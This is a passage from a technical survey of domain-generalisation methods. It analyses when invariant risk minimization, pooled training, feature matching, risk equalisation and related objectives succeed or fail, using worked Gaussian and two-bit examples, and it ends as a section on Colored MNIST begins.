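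Features that are unstable individually can be stable in combination. Suppose the two labels are equally common and one invariant feature, $c$, has mean $y$ and variance 1. Two domain-dependent features, $u$ and $v$, also have variance 1, but their means are $2y$ and $y$ in one source domain, and $y$ and $3y$ in the other. Both $u$ and $v$ relate to the label differently in the two domains, but $2u + v$ has mean $5y$ and variance 5 in both. The best classifier based on $2u + v$ is therefore the same in both domains, so the constraint doesn't exclude this combination.

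| Score used to predict the label | Error in both source domains | Error in a target where $u$ and $v$ have means $-2y$ and $-y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $2u + v$ | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| $c + 2u + v$ | 0.7% | 94.9% |

The exact IRM solution is the one in the last row.

The threshold comes from counting equations. For Gaussian features like these, the best weight on a feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. A combination of domain-dependent features with weights $p$ therefore looks invariant if

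$$p \cdot \mu_e = k\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every source domain } e$$

with the same number $k$ throughout. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns (the entries of $p$, and $k$). As long as $E \le d_e$, there are more unknowns than equations and a non-zero solution exists. Each new domain adds an equation, and once there are $d_e + 1$ sufficiently different ones, only $p = 0$ remains. In the example, a third domain where $u$ and $v$ have means $3y$ and $2y$ would give $2u + v$ a mean of $8y$ there. That rules it out, and no other combination of $u$ and $v$ takes its place.

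The exact count is slightly too low if the noise also differs between domains, because a single score can mix invariant and domain-dependent features, which adds another unknown. Suppose $u$ is the only domain-dependent feature, with mean $3y$ and variance 4 in one domain and mean $y$ and variance 1 in the other. The score $1.187c + 0.667u$ then has mean $3.19y$ and variance 3.19 in the first domain, and mean $1.85y$ and variance 1.85 in the second. The same classifier is therefore best in both, even though there are two domains and only one domain-dependent feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the variances that they describe as mild, but $d_e + 1$ domains with typical means can never meet it. One more domain solves the problem, and the number needed still grows in proportion to $d_e$.

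Their simulation had three invariant and six domain-dependent features, so the threshold was seven domains, while the older formula gives nine. With fewer than six source domains, IRM did about as well as pooled training and failed as badly when the domain-dependent features reversed their relation to the label. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor, and it occasionally did so with six. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the pooled solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

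Nobody knows how many domain-dependent features a photograph has. If drawings, paintings and photographs differ in ten hidden features, a learner would need eleven or twelve source domains by this count, while the image collections Chen and Seghouane used provide three.

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, report that a different training procedure can succeed below the threshold. It adjusts a copy of the model to one source domain, measures the copy's error on another source domain, and changes the original model to reduce that error. Their experimental results don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem describes only the exact solution of the IRM problem, and a particular training run may stop elsewhere.

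### Nonlinear predictors

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that each additional domain is not guaranteed to remove one degree of freedom for neural networks if the representation can be any function. They construct a predictor that, close to the mean of any source domain, uses only the invariant features. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, with the weights that pooled training would give them.

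Almost all source data fall in the first region, because Gaussian data in many dimensions lie at a predictable distance from their mean. With $d_e = 100$ and variance 1, that distance is about 10, and balls of radius 14 around the means miss at most four examples in a million. Only those few examples contribute to the IRMv1 penalty, which shrinks with the square of their share, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. In a target domain far from every source domain, nearly all examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves as if it had been trained on the pooled data. With three source domains and a target mean at least 44 units from the source means and their mirror images, this holds for all but about 0.014% of examples. If the domain-dependent features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the error rate is above 97%.

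The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. Training might produce a network that extrapolates better. Still, a small penalty on the source data is not evidence of invariance where there are no source data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on pooled training in the nonlinear setting. This holds for their construction, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs domains that barely overlap. They study the opposite case, in which every domain contains the same four inputs. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every domain, and $X_2$ differs from it with probability $\beta$, which varies between domains. This is a simplified version of the coloured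 digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM, with $X_1$ representing shape and $X_2$ representing colour.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.25$ and the two source domains have $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Pooled training relies on $X_2$, the more accurate predictor in both source domains, and is wrong 90% of the time in a target domain with $\beta = 0.9$. Full IRM, with no restriction on the final classifier, relies on $X_1$ and is wrong 25% of the time. In this example, two source domains are enough for the invariance constraint to help.

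Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two domains are enough for full IRM to find the right set of invariant predictors, provided that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and that their probabilities are analytic functions (a strong kind of smoothness) of the domain's parameters. A representation groups inputs, and it is invariant if each group has the same average label in every domain. If a group's average label varies with the parameters at all, it will almost certainly differ between two randomly chosen domains. Finitely many inputs allow only finitely many groupings, so two domains are almost certainly enough to rule out every grouping that isn't invariant.

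This is compatible with the threshold for Gaussian features. Continuous features allow infinitely many groupings, so one can tailor a grouping to the particular source domains, as with $2u + v$.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

These two-domain guarantees apply to full IRM, but in practice people train with IRMv1. Its penalty tests only whether multiplying the prediction by some number would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues show that predictors that are not invariant can pass this test, even with unlimited data.

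Their example uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and source domains with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Consider predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and write $b = 1 - 2\beta$, which is 0.6 in one domain and 0.5 in the other. For squared error, the penalty is zero if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.6\,b\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

in both domains. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $1.6\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, and then $w_1$ is 0 or 0.8. These are the invariant predictors that full IRM also allows. The other possibility is $w_1 = 0.625$, and then $w_2$ is about $+0.33$ or $-0.33$. Bottou supplied this derivation after the researchers had found the extra solutions numerically.

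The table compares the results, where the loss is half the squared error. The outputs for $X_1 = -1$ mirror those shown.

| Predictor | Output if $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | Output if $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
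| IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 gives the extra solution because that solution has a lower loss on the source domains than the invariant predictor, but this solution does worse than pooled training in the target domain. Increasing the penalty weight makes target performance worse, since the solution moves steadily from the pooled predictor towards the one in the last row.

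The domain with $\beta = 0.2$ shows why the penalty misses the problem. When both inputs are $+1$, the average label is 0.946 and the output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When the inputs differ, the average is 0.385 and the output of 0.294 is too low. Multiplying all outputs by a number slightly above 1 would improve the output that is too low and worsen the one that is too high, and the two effects cancel exactly. They also cancel at $\beta = 0.25$, although the average label when the inputs differ is then 0.5. Full IRM compares these averages directly, so it rejects the predictor.

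More domains don't help, because the equation above is linear in $b$ and a predictor that satisfies it at two values of $b$ therefore satisfies it at all of them. IRMv1 has the same extra solution even with a hundred source domains, and minimising its objective will yield that solution as long as $\beta$ is below 0.28 in each domain.

The failure is narrower than it appears from the losses. All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they all classify 90% of cases correctly in every domain and go wrong only in their confidence. The extra solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, which excludes the original coloured digits, where $\alpha$ is 0.25. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured to match the failing example, IRMv1 lost its advantage over pooled training but did about equally well.

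With three source domains at $\alpha = 0.25$, the strict version of the IRMv1 constraint gives the invariant predictor. However, if sampling error changes the error rates of $X_1$ and $X_2$ by half a percentage point or less, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint. A moderate penalty weight avoids this, but there is no established way to choose one.

Even full IRM with unlimited data can select a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains in which the label has a fixed relation to $X_1$ alone and to $X_2$ alone, but not to the pair. The predictor based on $X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The one based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the domain and ranges from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all source domains, IRM selects the predictor based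 on $X_2$. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ becomes zero for nearly every example and this predictor's loss rises to 0.5, the same as that of a predictor that ignores the input.

### When pooled training does as well

Whether IRM can improve on ERM depends on how the domains differ. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods under several kinds of shift and worked out how many examples each needs.

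Under covariate shift, pooled training and IRM arrive at the same predictor given enough data, because pooled training finds the average label for each input, which already satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. The upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs are also nearly the same. With a million candidate predictors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the leading term of the bound is about 4% larger for IRM. Similar upper bounds don't prove that the methods learn equally fast in practice.

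The two methods also tie only if every domain contains the full range of inputs. Photographs labelled by people come close to covariate shift in other respects, which may partly explain why special objectives gain so little on image collections. But if no source domain includes a cow on a beach, the theorem doesn't guarantee that either method will recognise one.

The methods give different results when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden confounder with it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear models of this kind, pooled training remains biased even with unlimited data. IRM gets within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right weights if the number of examples grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the amount by which a predictor may violate the constraint. (Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof, which Ahuja and colleagues then repaired.)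 The result assumes a finite list of candidate predictors that includes the right one and excludes any close to zero. It also requires at least as many sufficiently different domains as inputs. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the causal features, the required number of domains grows as the number of inputs to the power $p$. For ten inputs and a cubic relation, that is on the order of a thousand domains.

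Their experiments used four versions of the coloured digits, each with two source domains. IRM and pooled training did about equally well in the version with covariate shift, and IRM did better in the other three. Where a hidden confounder linked colour and label, IRM had an error of 45%, which is hardly better than guessing, and pooled training had an error of 70%.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, set out conditions for success with a limited number of domains. In their model, the label depends only on causal features, and the domain-dependent features add no information about it once the causal ones are known. They assume that the input always contains enough information about the causal features to determine the label's probabilities, and that the source domains together contain every value of the causal features. They count a predictor as successful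 if it is optimal in every domain.

Two necessary conditions follow almost directly. The predictor must be the best possible one in each source domain, and its representation must keep all the information that the input holds about the causal features. A predictor that is best in each source domain is certain to succeed if it also meets any one of these conditions:

- Its representation is itself invariant, so that changes in the domain-dependent features don't affect it.
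- The source domains together contain every combination of causal and domain-dependent features.
- It is also best on every altered version of the source data that leaves the causal features intact, such as pictures with new backgrounds.

With ten kinds of animal and ten backgrounds, the condition on combinations requires all 100 pairs to occur somewhere in the source data. The proof is simple because the target contains no unfamiliar input. Pooled training with enough data would also succeed, so this condition gives no reason to prefer a special training objective.

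The conditions that Vuong and colleagues call "necessary" are necessary only under their definition of success. In the infection example, the causal predictor doesn't meet the requirement to be best in each source domain, yet it does better in the worst case than any other linear predictor. The model excludes this example because temperature carries extra information about severity, and it excludes the original coloured digits for the same reason.

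Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods do poorly because they break one of two necessary conditions. Their argument is convincing for methods that force features to have the same distribution in every domain. If 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 30% in another, such a method predicts illness at the same rate in both, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. The argument doesn't explain IRM's record, because by their own analysis IRM's aim breaks neither condition.

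Their own method matches features only among examples with similar predictions. It averaged 64.6% accuracy on five image collections, compared with 63.3% for pooled training and 61.6% for IRM. In their results, other methods were ahead on two of the five collections, although they write that theirs beat every other method on all five.

### Does a larger shift among the sources help?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation for the good results of pooled training. They argue that it approaches invariant prediction as the source domains become more different from one another. (They contrast this with work by Wang, Wu and Zhang, who attribute poor generalisation to a lack of source domains.)

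Their starting point is a regression much like the infection example. If the noise in severity has variance $b$ and the noise in temperature has variance $c$, pooled training gives temperature the weight $b/(b+c)$, which approaches zero when $c is much larger than $b$. In their experiment $b$ is 1, and they compare three domains, where $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, with thirty domains, where $c$ runs from 1 to 30. The predictor learned from thirty domains is closer to the causal one.

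The cause, however, is the amount of noise in the temperature readings. The weight that pooled training gives to temperature depends on the average of $c$, which is 2 in the small set and 15.5 in the large one, so the weights are about 0.33 and 0.06. Three identical domains with $c = 15.5$ would also give 0.06, even though there is no shift between them.

The same objection applies to their experiment with coloured digits. When colour disagreed with the label in 10% of images in one source domain and 20% in the other, pooled training reached 28.3% accuracy in a target domain where they disagreed in 90%. With source rates of 10% and 50%, it reached 49.5%. A network trained on grey images, which cannot use colour, reached 64.5%. But equal amounts of data with rates of 10% and 50% give the same pooled distribution as two domains that both have a rate of 30%, so pooled training cannot use the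 difference between the domains. IRM uses that difference, and its accuracy rose from 15.2% with the first pair of rates to 57.4% with the second.

Zheng and Teng also prove a bound on the share of source domains in which a predictor is far from the true labelling rule. The bound gets smaller as $\alpha$, an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between domains, increases. Identical domains satisfy any such limit, so the bound cannot show that a larger shift helps. It also requires at least $2e^{\alpha} + 1$ domains, so with three source domains no shift is allowed. As worded, the bound covers any predictor, including one that is wrong everywhere, so it must need some further condition on how the predictor was trained.

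Varied domains still help pooled training when they weaken a misleading relation in the merged data, as the third country did in the cow example.

### Targets unrelated to the sources

All of these guarantees have to assume some link between the sources and the target. For any predictor, however it was trained, there could be a target with the same inputs as the sources in which every label is the opposite of the predictor's output. The predictor's error on that target would be 100%, and the source data cannot rule the target out.

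Kamath and colleagues give an example in which two-bit domains change gradually along a line from 0 to 1. In the first quarter, $X_1$ disagrees with the label 10% of the time and only the reliability of $X_2$ varies. Beyond that point, $X_1$ becomes steadily less reliable, until it is almost always wrong near the far end. Even with infinitely many source domains from the first quarter, a learner would see the same relation between $X_1$ and the label in all of them. The learner would need either data from further along the line or outside knowledge of what produces $X_1$ to know that this relation changes there.

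## Other training objectives that use several source domains

IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. Other objectives hold something else equal across domains, such as the distribution of the features or the size of the error. Whether this helps depends on how the domains differ, as the infection example shows. Suppose a developer has data from two hospitals, all noise is Gaussian, and the hospitals differ in one of these ways:

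- *Different thermometers*: the noise in temperature has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in the other. Exposure has variance 10 and the noise in severity has variance 1 in both.
- *Different exposure*: exposure has variance 10 in one hospital and 20 in the other. Both noise terms have variance 1.
- *Different exposure and severity noise*: both have variance 10 in one hospital and 20 in the other, and the noise in temperature has variance 1. This is the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues.

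A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, where $X_1$ is exposure and $X_2$ is temperature, has the mean squared error

$$(1-a-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + (1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_Y) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2)$$

The table gives the weights $a$ and $b$ that minimise the total error when each requirement holds exactly. The causal predictor has weights 1 and 0.

| Objective | Different thermometers | Different exposure | Different exposure and severity noise |
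|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.94 |
| Same feature distribution | 1, 0 | −0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| Same risk | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| Lowest risk in the worst domain | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Same gradient | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| IRM | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 |

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training objectives that equalise different quantities across domains have had successes. If the causal features have the same distribution in every domain and the same relation to the label, a predictor that uses only those features has the same feature distribution and the same risk in every domain. Under a slightly stronger condition, it also has the same gradient. But a predictor can satisfy these equalities without relying on causal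 features, and if the causal features themselves vary between domains, the causal predictor may not satisfy them.

### Matching feature distributions

Domain-adversarial training puts two classifiers on top of a representation $\Phi$. One, $w$, predicts the label, and the other, $d$, predicts which domain the example came from. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe the version for several source domains, which amounts to

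$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{d}\ \sum_{e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi) - \lambda\,L^e(d\circ\Phi)\big]$$

where $L^e$ is the domain classifier's loss on examples from domain $e$. Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower this loss and the representation to raise it, until the features no longer reveal the domain. A layer that reverses the sign of the gradient lets both happen in the same training step.

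Other methods measure the difference between feature distributions directly. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the covariance matrices $C_e$ of the features, while maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the features after a further transformation $\psi$:

$$\|C_e - C_{e'}\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\psi(\Phi(X^e)) - \mathbb{E}\,\psi(\Phi(X^{e'}))\,\big\|^2$$

Two different distributions can have the same covariances, but with a suitable $\psi$ the second penalty is zero only if the distributions are identical.

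Matching feature distributions across domains can fail, as it does for the hospitals with different exposure. Matching rules out exposure, and the only linear feature with the same distribution in both hospitals is temperature minus exposure, which is only noise. Using it to predict severity gives errors of 10.5 and 20.5, hardly better than the 11 and 21 from always predicting zero. The causal predictor has an error of 1 in both hospitals. Severity varies more in the second hospital, so no feature with a fixed distribution could stay close to it in both.

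The same problem arises in classification when label frequencies differ. With 10% of patients ill in one hospital and 30% in another, perfectly matched features force the two error rates to add up to at least 20%, as the previous section explained. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching and any number of labels:

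$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{D_Y} - \sqrt{D_\Phi}\Big)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the error rates in the two domains. $D_Y$ and $D_\Phi$ are the Jensen–Shannon divergences (measures of how much two distributions differ) between the domains' labels and between their features. The bound applies when $D_Y$ is at least as large as $D_\Phi$, and matching the features more closely raises it. For the two hospitals the bound is only about 2%, so it can greatly understate the damage.

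Equal label frequencies don't make matching safe either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains. Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes the distributions identical, but every point now has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier that uses these features therefore has error rates in the two domains that add up to 100%. If both domains were labelled sources, this conflict would show up as a high classification error during training, but a conflict with an unseen target would not.

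The original argument for domain-adversarial training came from domain adaptation. It uses a bound in which the target error depends on the difference between source and target, so matching those two makes sense. In domain generalisation one can only match the sources to one another. Sicilia and colleagues adapt a bound that partly justifies this:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \lambda_\pi + \sum_i \pi_i\,\varepsilon_i + \tfrac12 \min_{S \in \mathcal{M}} d(S, T) + \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} d(P_i, P_j)$$

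The $\pi_i$ are weights on the sources $P_i$, $d$ measures the difference between two input distributions, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of mixtures of the sources. The term $\lambda_\pi$ is small if, for each source, some predictor does well on both that source and the target $T$. Matching the sources reduces the last term, but it may increase the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, because similar sources have a narrower range of mixtures. It may also increase $\lambda_\pi$. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) warn in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that removing information to make domains more alike can introduce an error that nobody can observe without target labels.

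One remedy is to match features separately for each label, for example with one domain classifier per label. This suits label shift, where only the label frequencies change. As Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out, in the noiseless case the true labelling function's output matches across domains within each label, but its overall distribution doesn't match whenever label frequencies differ. Matching by label doesn't help when the features are causes of the label and their distribution changes. Among patients with a severity of 1, average exposure is 0.91 in the hospital where exposure has variance 10 and 0.95 where it has variance 20, so matching by severity still rules out exposure, the true cause.

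### Equalising risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose penalising differences in risk. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ is the number of source domains. If the hospitals have different thermometers, any weight on temperature makes the error larger where the thermometers are worse. The causal predictor has an error of 1 in both, so a strong penalty favours it. The penalty weakens rapidly near the solution, though, and even with $\beta = 10{,}000$ temperature still has a weight of about 0.03.

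V-REx fails when some domains have more inherent noise than others. When severity is noisier in the second hospital, the causal predictor has an error of 10 in the first hospital and 20 in the second, while a predictor that outputs the temperature has an error of 1 in both. V-REx therefore chooses the temperature predictor. If the first hospital then gives every patient a drug that holds temperature at normal, this predictor's error there rises to 20, twice that of the causal predictor. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from inherent noise, and that IRM has the advantage in such cases.

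They also prove that equal risks across domains can identify the causes of the label in linear models. The causes must be among the inputs, the label must be equally predictable for all inputs, and each input must be fixed at three different values, each in a separate domain. Ten inputs would therefore need thirty domains. Two values per input are not enough because the risk is a quadratic function of the fixed value. If one hospital held temperature at one degree above normal and another at one degree below, a predictor that used temperature would have the same risk in both. Its risk would differ in a third hospital that held temperature at normal.

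Under covariate shift, V-REx may help where IRM does not, because it makes a model with limited capacity use more of that capacity on domains where the model performs badly. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argued that V-REx's theoretical basis was incomplete and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for setting its strength.

### Minimising the worst domain's risk

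Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest of the source risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{e}\ R^e(\theta)$$

The risk on a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the risks on the individual sources, so it never exceeds the largest of them, which group DRO minimises. Group DRO therefore suits a target that is a mixture of the source populations in unknown proportions. It is also suitable if one population is rare and pooled training would neglect it.

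This objective is less suitable if the target lies outside the range of the sources. When the two source hospitals have thermometers of different quality, it fits the model to the hospital with the worse ones, and the model still gives temperature a weight of 0.20. That weight could lead to large errors at a hospital whose thermometers are far worse. When the hospitals differ in how noisy severity is, the objective fits the model only to the noisier hospital.

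Krueger and colleagues extend Group DRO to domains outside that range by allowing negative weights. Their second method, MM-REx, minimises

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(\theta)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest weight that any source may have. A value of zero gives Group DRO. With two domains and a value of −0.5, the method minimises 1.5 times the larger risk minus half the smaller one. The permitted combinations then include the domain with $s = 5$ from the discussion of causal predictors. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the method comes closer to requiring equal risks, so it has the same trouble with noisy domains.

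### Matching gradients and rehearsing the shift

The gradient $G_e = \nabla R^e(\theta)$ describes how the parameters should change to reduce the risk in domain $e$. If two domains call for opposite changes, the model may be relying on something that differs between them. The method Fish rewards agreement:

$$\frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{m(m-1)}\sum_{e\neq e'} G_e\cdot G_{e'}$$

The inner product also grows with the length of the gradients, so a model can get a higher reward by making large errors whose gradients point the same way. IGA (inter-gradient alignment) avoids this by penalising the variance between the gradients instead. A strong IGA penalty gives the weights in the "same gradient" row of the table.

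Fishr compares how much gradients vary within each domain. It computes a separate gradient for each example, takes the variance $v_e$ of these gradients in each domain, and penalises differences between domains:

$$\frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$. Noisier labels also make gradients more variable, so this penalty can be large when label noise differs between domains, even if the model does not rely on a spurious feature.

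Meta-learning rehearses the move to a new domain during training. In MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), each step divides the source domains into a group $A$ for practice and a group $B$ for testing. The method asks how well the model would do on $B$ after a small gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $A$:

$$R^A(\theta) + \gamma R^B(\theta - \alpha G_A)\ \approx\ R^A(\theta) + \gamma R^B(\theta) - \gamma\alpha\, G_A\cdot G_B$$

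The approximation on the right holds for small steps and contains the same inner product as Fish, so Zhang and colleagues consider the two methods similar. Training exposes the model only to differences that occur among the sources. A model trained on cartoons, paintings and sketches in turn encounters changes of style, but not of camera angle if all the pictures show animals from the side.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, apply a penalty to individual parameters. They define the sensitivity of a model $f$ to parameter $\theta_k$ as

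$$s_k = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\partial f(X)/\partial\theta_k\big\|^2$$

The method estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes in a parameter. If this sensitivity differs greatly between source domains, the method treats the parameter as specific to certain domains and discourages the model from relying on it. For a linear predictor, however, the sensitivity to the weight on exposure is proportional to the variance of exposure when exposure has mean zero. The method would therefore penalise the causal weight if exposure varied more in one hospital than in the other, much as feature matching does.

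### Repairs to IRM

In the game that Ahuja and colleagues proposed, which averages one classifier per domain, equilibrium requires each classifier to satisfy

$$w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\ R^e\Big(\tfrac1m\big(\bar w + \textstyle\sum_{q\neq e} w^q\big)\circ\Phi\Big)$$

This enforces invariance because, at equilibrium, no permitted classifier does better in any domain than the average does. Suppose some classifier $w'$ did better in domain $e$. Changing that domain's own classifier to $m w' - \sum_{q \ne e} w^q$ would make the average equal to $w'$, so the game would not be in equilibrium. The argument requires that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted.

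No known method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of this game, and training oscillated in the experiments. The domain in which colour was more reliable pulled the average towards using colour, and the other pulled it back. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the source data fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works if one knows that high accuracy comes from a shortcut, but on ordinary data high accuracy may mean the model is good.

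Another repair targets features that look invariant in the sources but change in the target, such as the score $2u + v$ in the previous section. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, add a term to the IRMv1 loss:

$$L_{\text{IRM}} + \eta\, H(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$$

The conditional entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the features are among examples with the same label. The idea of limiting it comes from the *information bottleneck*, the principle that features should retain little about the input beyond what helps to predict the label. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a feature is a weighted sum of an invariant part and a spurious part, a suitable limit on this entropy removes the spurious part. They assume that the two parts are independent given the label and have equal variance within each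 class, and that the invariant part has the lower entropy.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption about entropy. Gaussian variables with equal variance have equal entropy, so the proof doesn't apply to the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. If cows always stand in front of the same green field but vary in shape and pose, the background has the lower entropy and the penalty favours the wrong feature.

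Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the quantity that IRM holds constant. Their "reciprocal twin", MRI, requires the average output for a given label, not the average label for a given output, to be the same in every domain. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]\ \text{ to be equal in all source domains}$$

This constraint solves the two-bit example in which IRMv1 fails. For a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the expectation is $0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2$ in one domain and $0.8\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$ in the other. These are equal only if $w_2 = 0$, and minimising the squared error then gives $w_1 = 0.8$, the invariant predictor. Because the constraint is linear in the weights, it has none of the extra solutions that mislead IRMv1.

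For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if there are more source domains than spurious features and the domains are sufficiently varied. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian noise or binary labels, but it requires the label distribution to be the same in every domain. The original infection example violates this requirement, because severity has variance 20 in one hospital and 40 in the other. In that example, the best predictor that satisfies MRI-v1's constraint always outputs zero. MRI-v1 is also insensitive to differences in thermometer noise, because extra noise doesn't change the average temperature at a given severity.

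### Methods that ignore domain labels

Some methods aim at unseen domains without using the record of which example came from where. One way is to create new variation. Mixup blends pairs of training examples and their labels. SagNet (style-agnostic network) instead gives one image the style of another, using an operation that replaces the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature:

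$$\sigma(u)\,\frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \mu(u)$$

Here $z$ holds the values of one feature across the first image, and $u$ holds the values of that feature across the second. The operation changes overall colour and texture but largely preserves the layout. This is useful if style is unrelated to the label, as with drawings and photographs of dogs, but it can do harm if style matters, for instance if the overall brightness of a scan indicates disease. The operation also keeps the pasture behind a cow, because the background is part of the layout.

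Another method is to cut an animal out of an image, put it on a different background and penalise any difference in the model's features between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a few hundred such pairs brought significant improvements, while pairs made by cropping, scaling or flipping did not. To use this method, someone must know beforehand that the background shouldn't matter.

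*Weight averaging* leaves the training data unchanged. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the parameters from many steps of a training run, and other methods average separately trained models. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the average of two models is right although both models are wrong. In training, dogs are black and appear on floors, cows are spotted and appear on grass, and camels are brown and appear on sand. One model relies on shape and background, and the other on shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model can mistake it for a cow and the second for a camel, but their average can still favour "dog" because the dog's shape counts towards that answer in both models.

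| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the example, the two models' scores match on the shape but have different errors, so averaging the scores gives the right answer. This is close to averaging the models' parameters if the parameters are similar. Lin and colleagues conclude that using many different spurious features can be better than trying to remove them all.

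This depends on the models making different mistakes with similar confidence. If both relied on the background, the average would too. If the fur model's scores were three times as large, the average would favour camel. With only two possible labels, averaging two wrong models always gives a wrong answer, but averaging can still help when only one is wrong.

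## Experiments on data built to contain a misleading feature

When a model fails on photographs from a new source, it is often hard to tell whether it relied on the background, the lighting or something nobody thought of. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by building the data themselves, choosing which feature is stable, which one misleads, and how each relates to the label in every domain. They then know the best accuracy an invariant predictor can reach, and they can train a comparison model without the misleading feature to see how close a real network gets to that accuracy.

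### Colored MNIST

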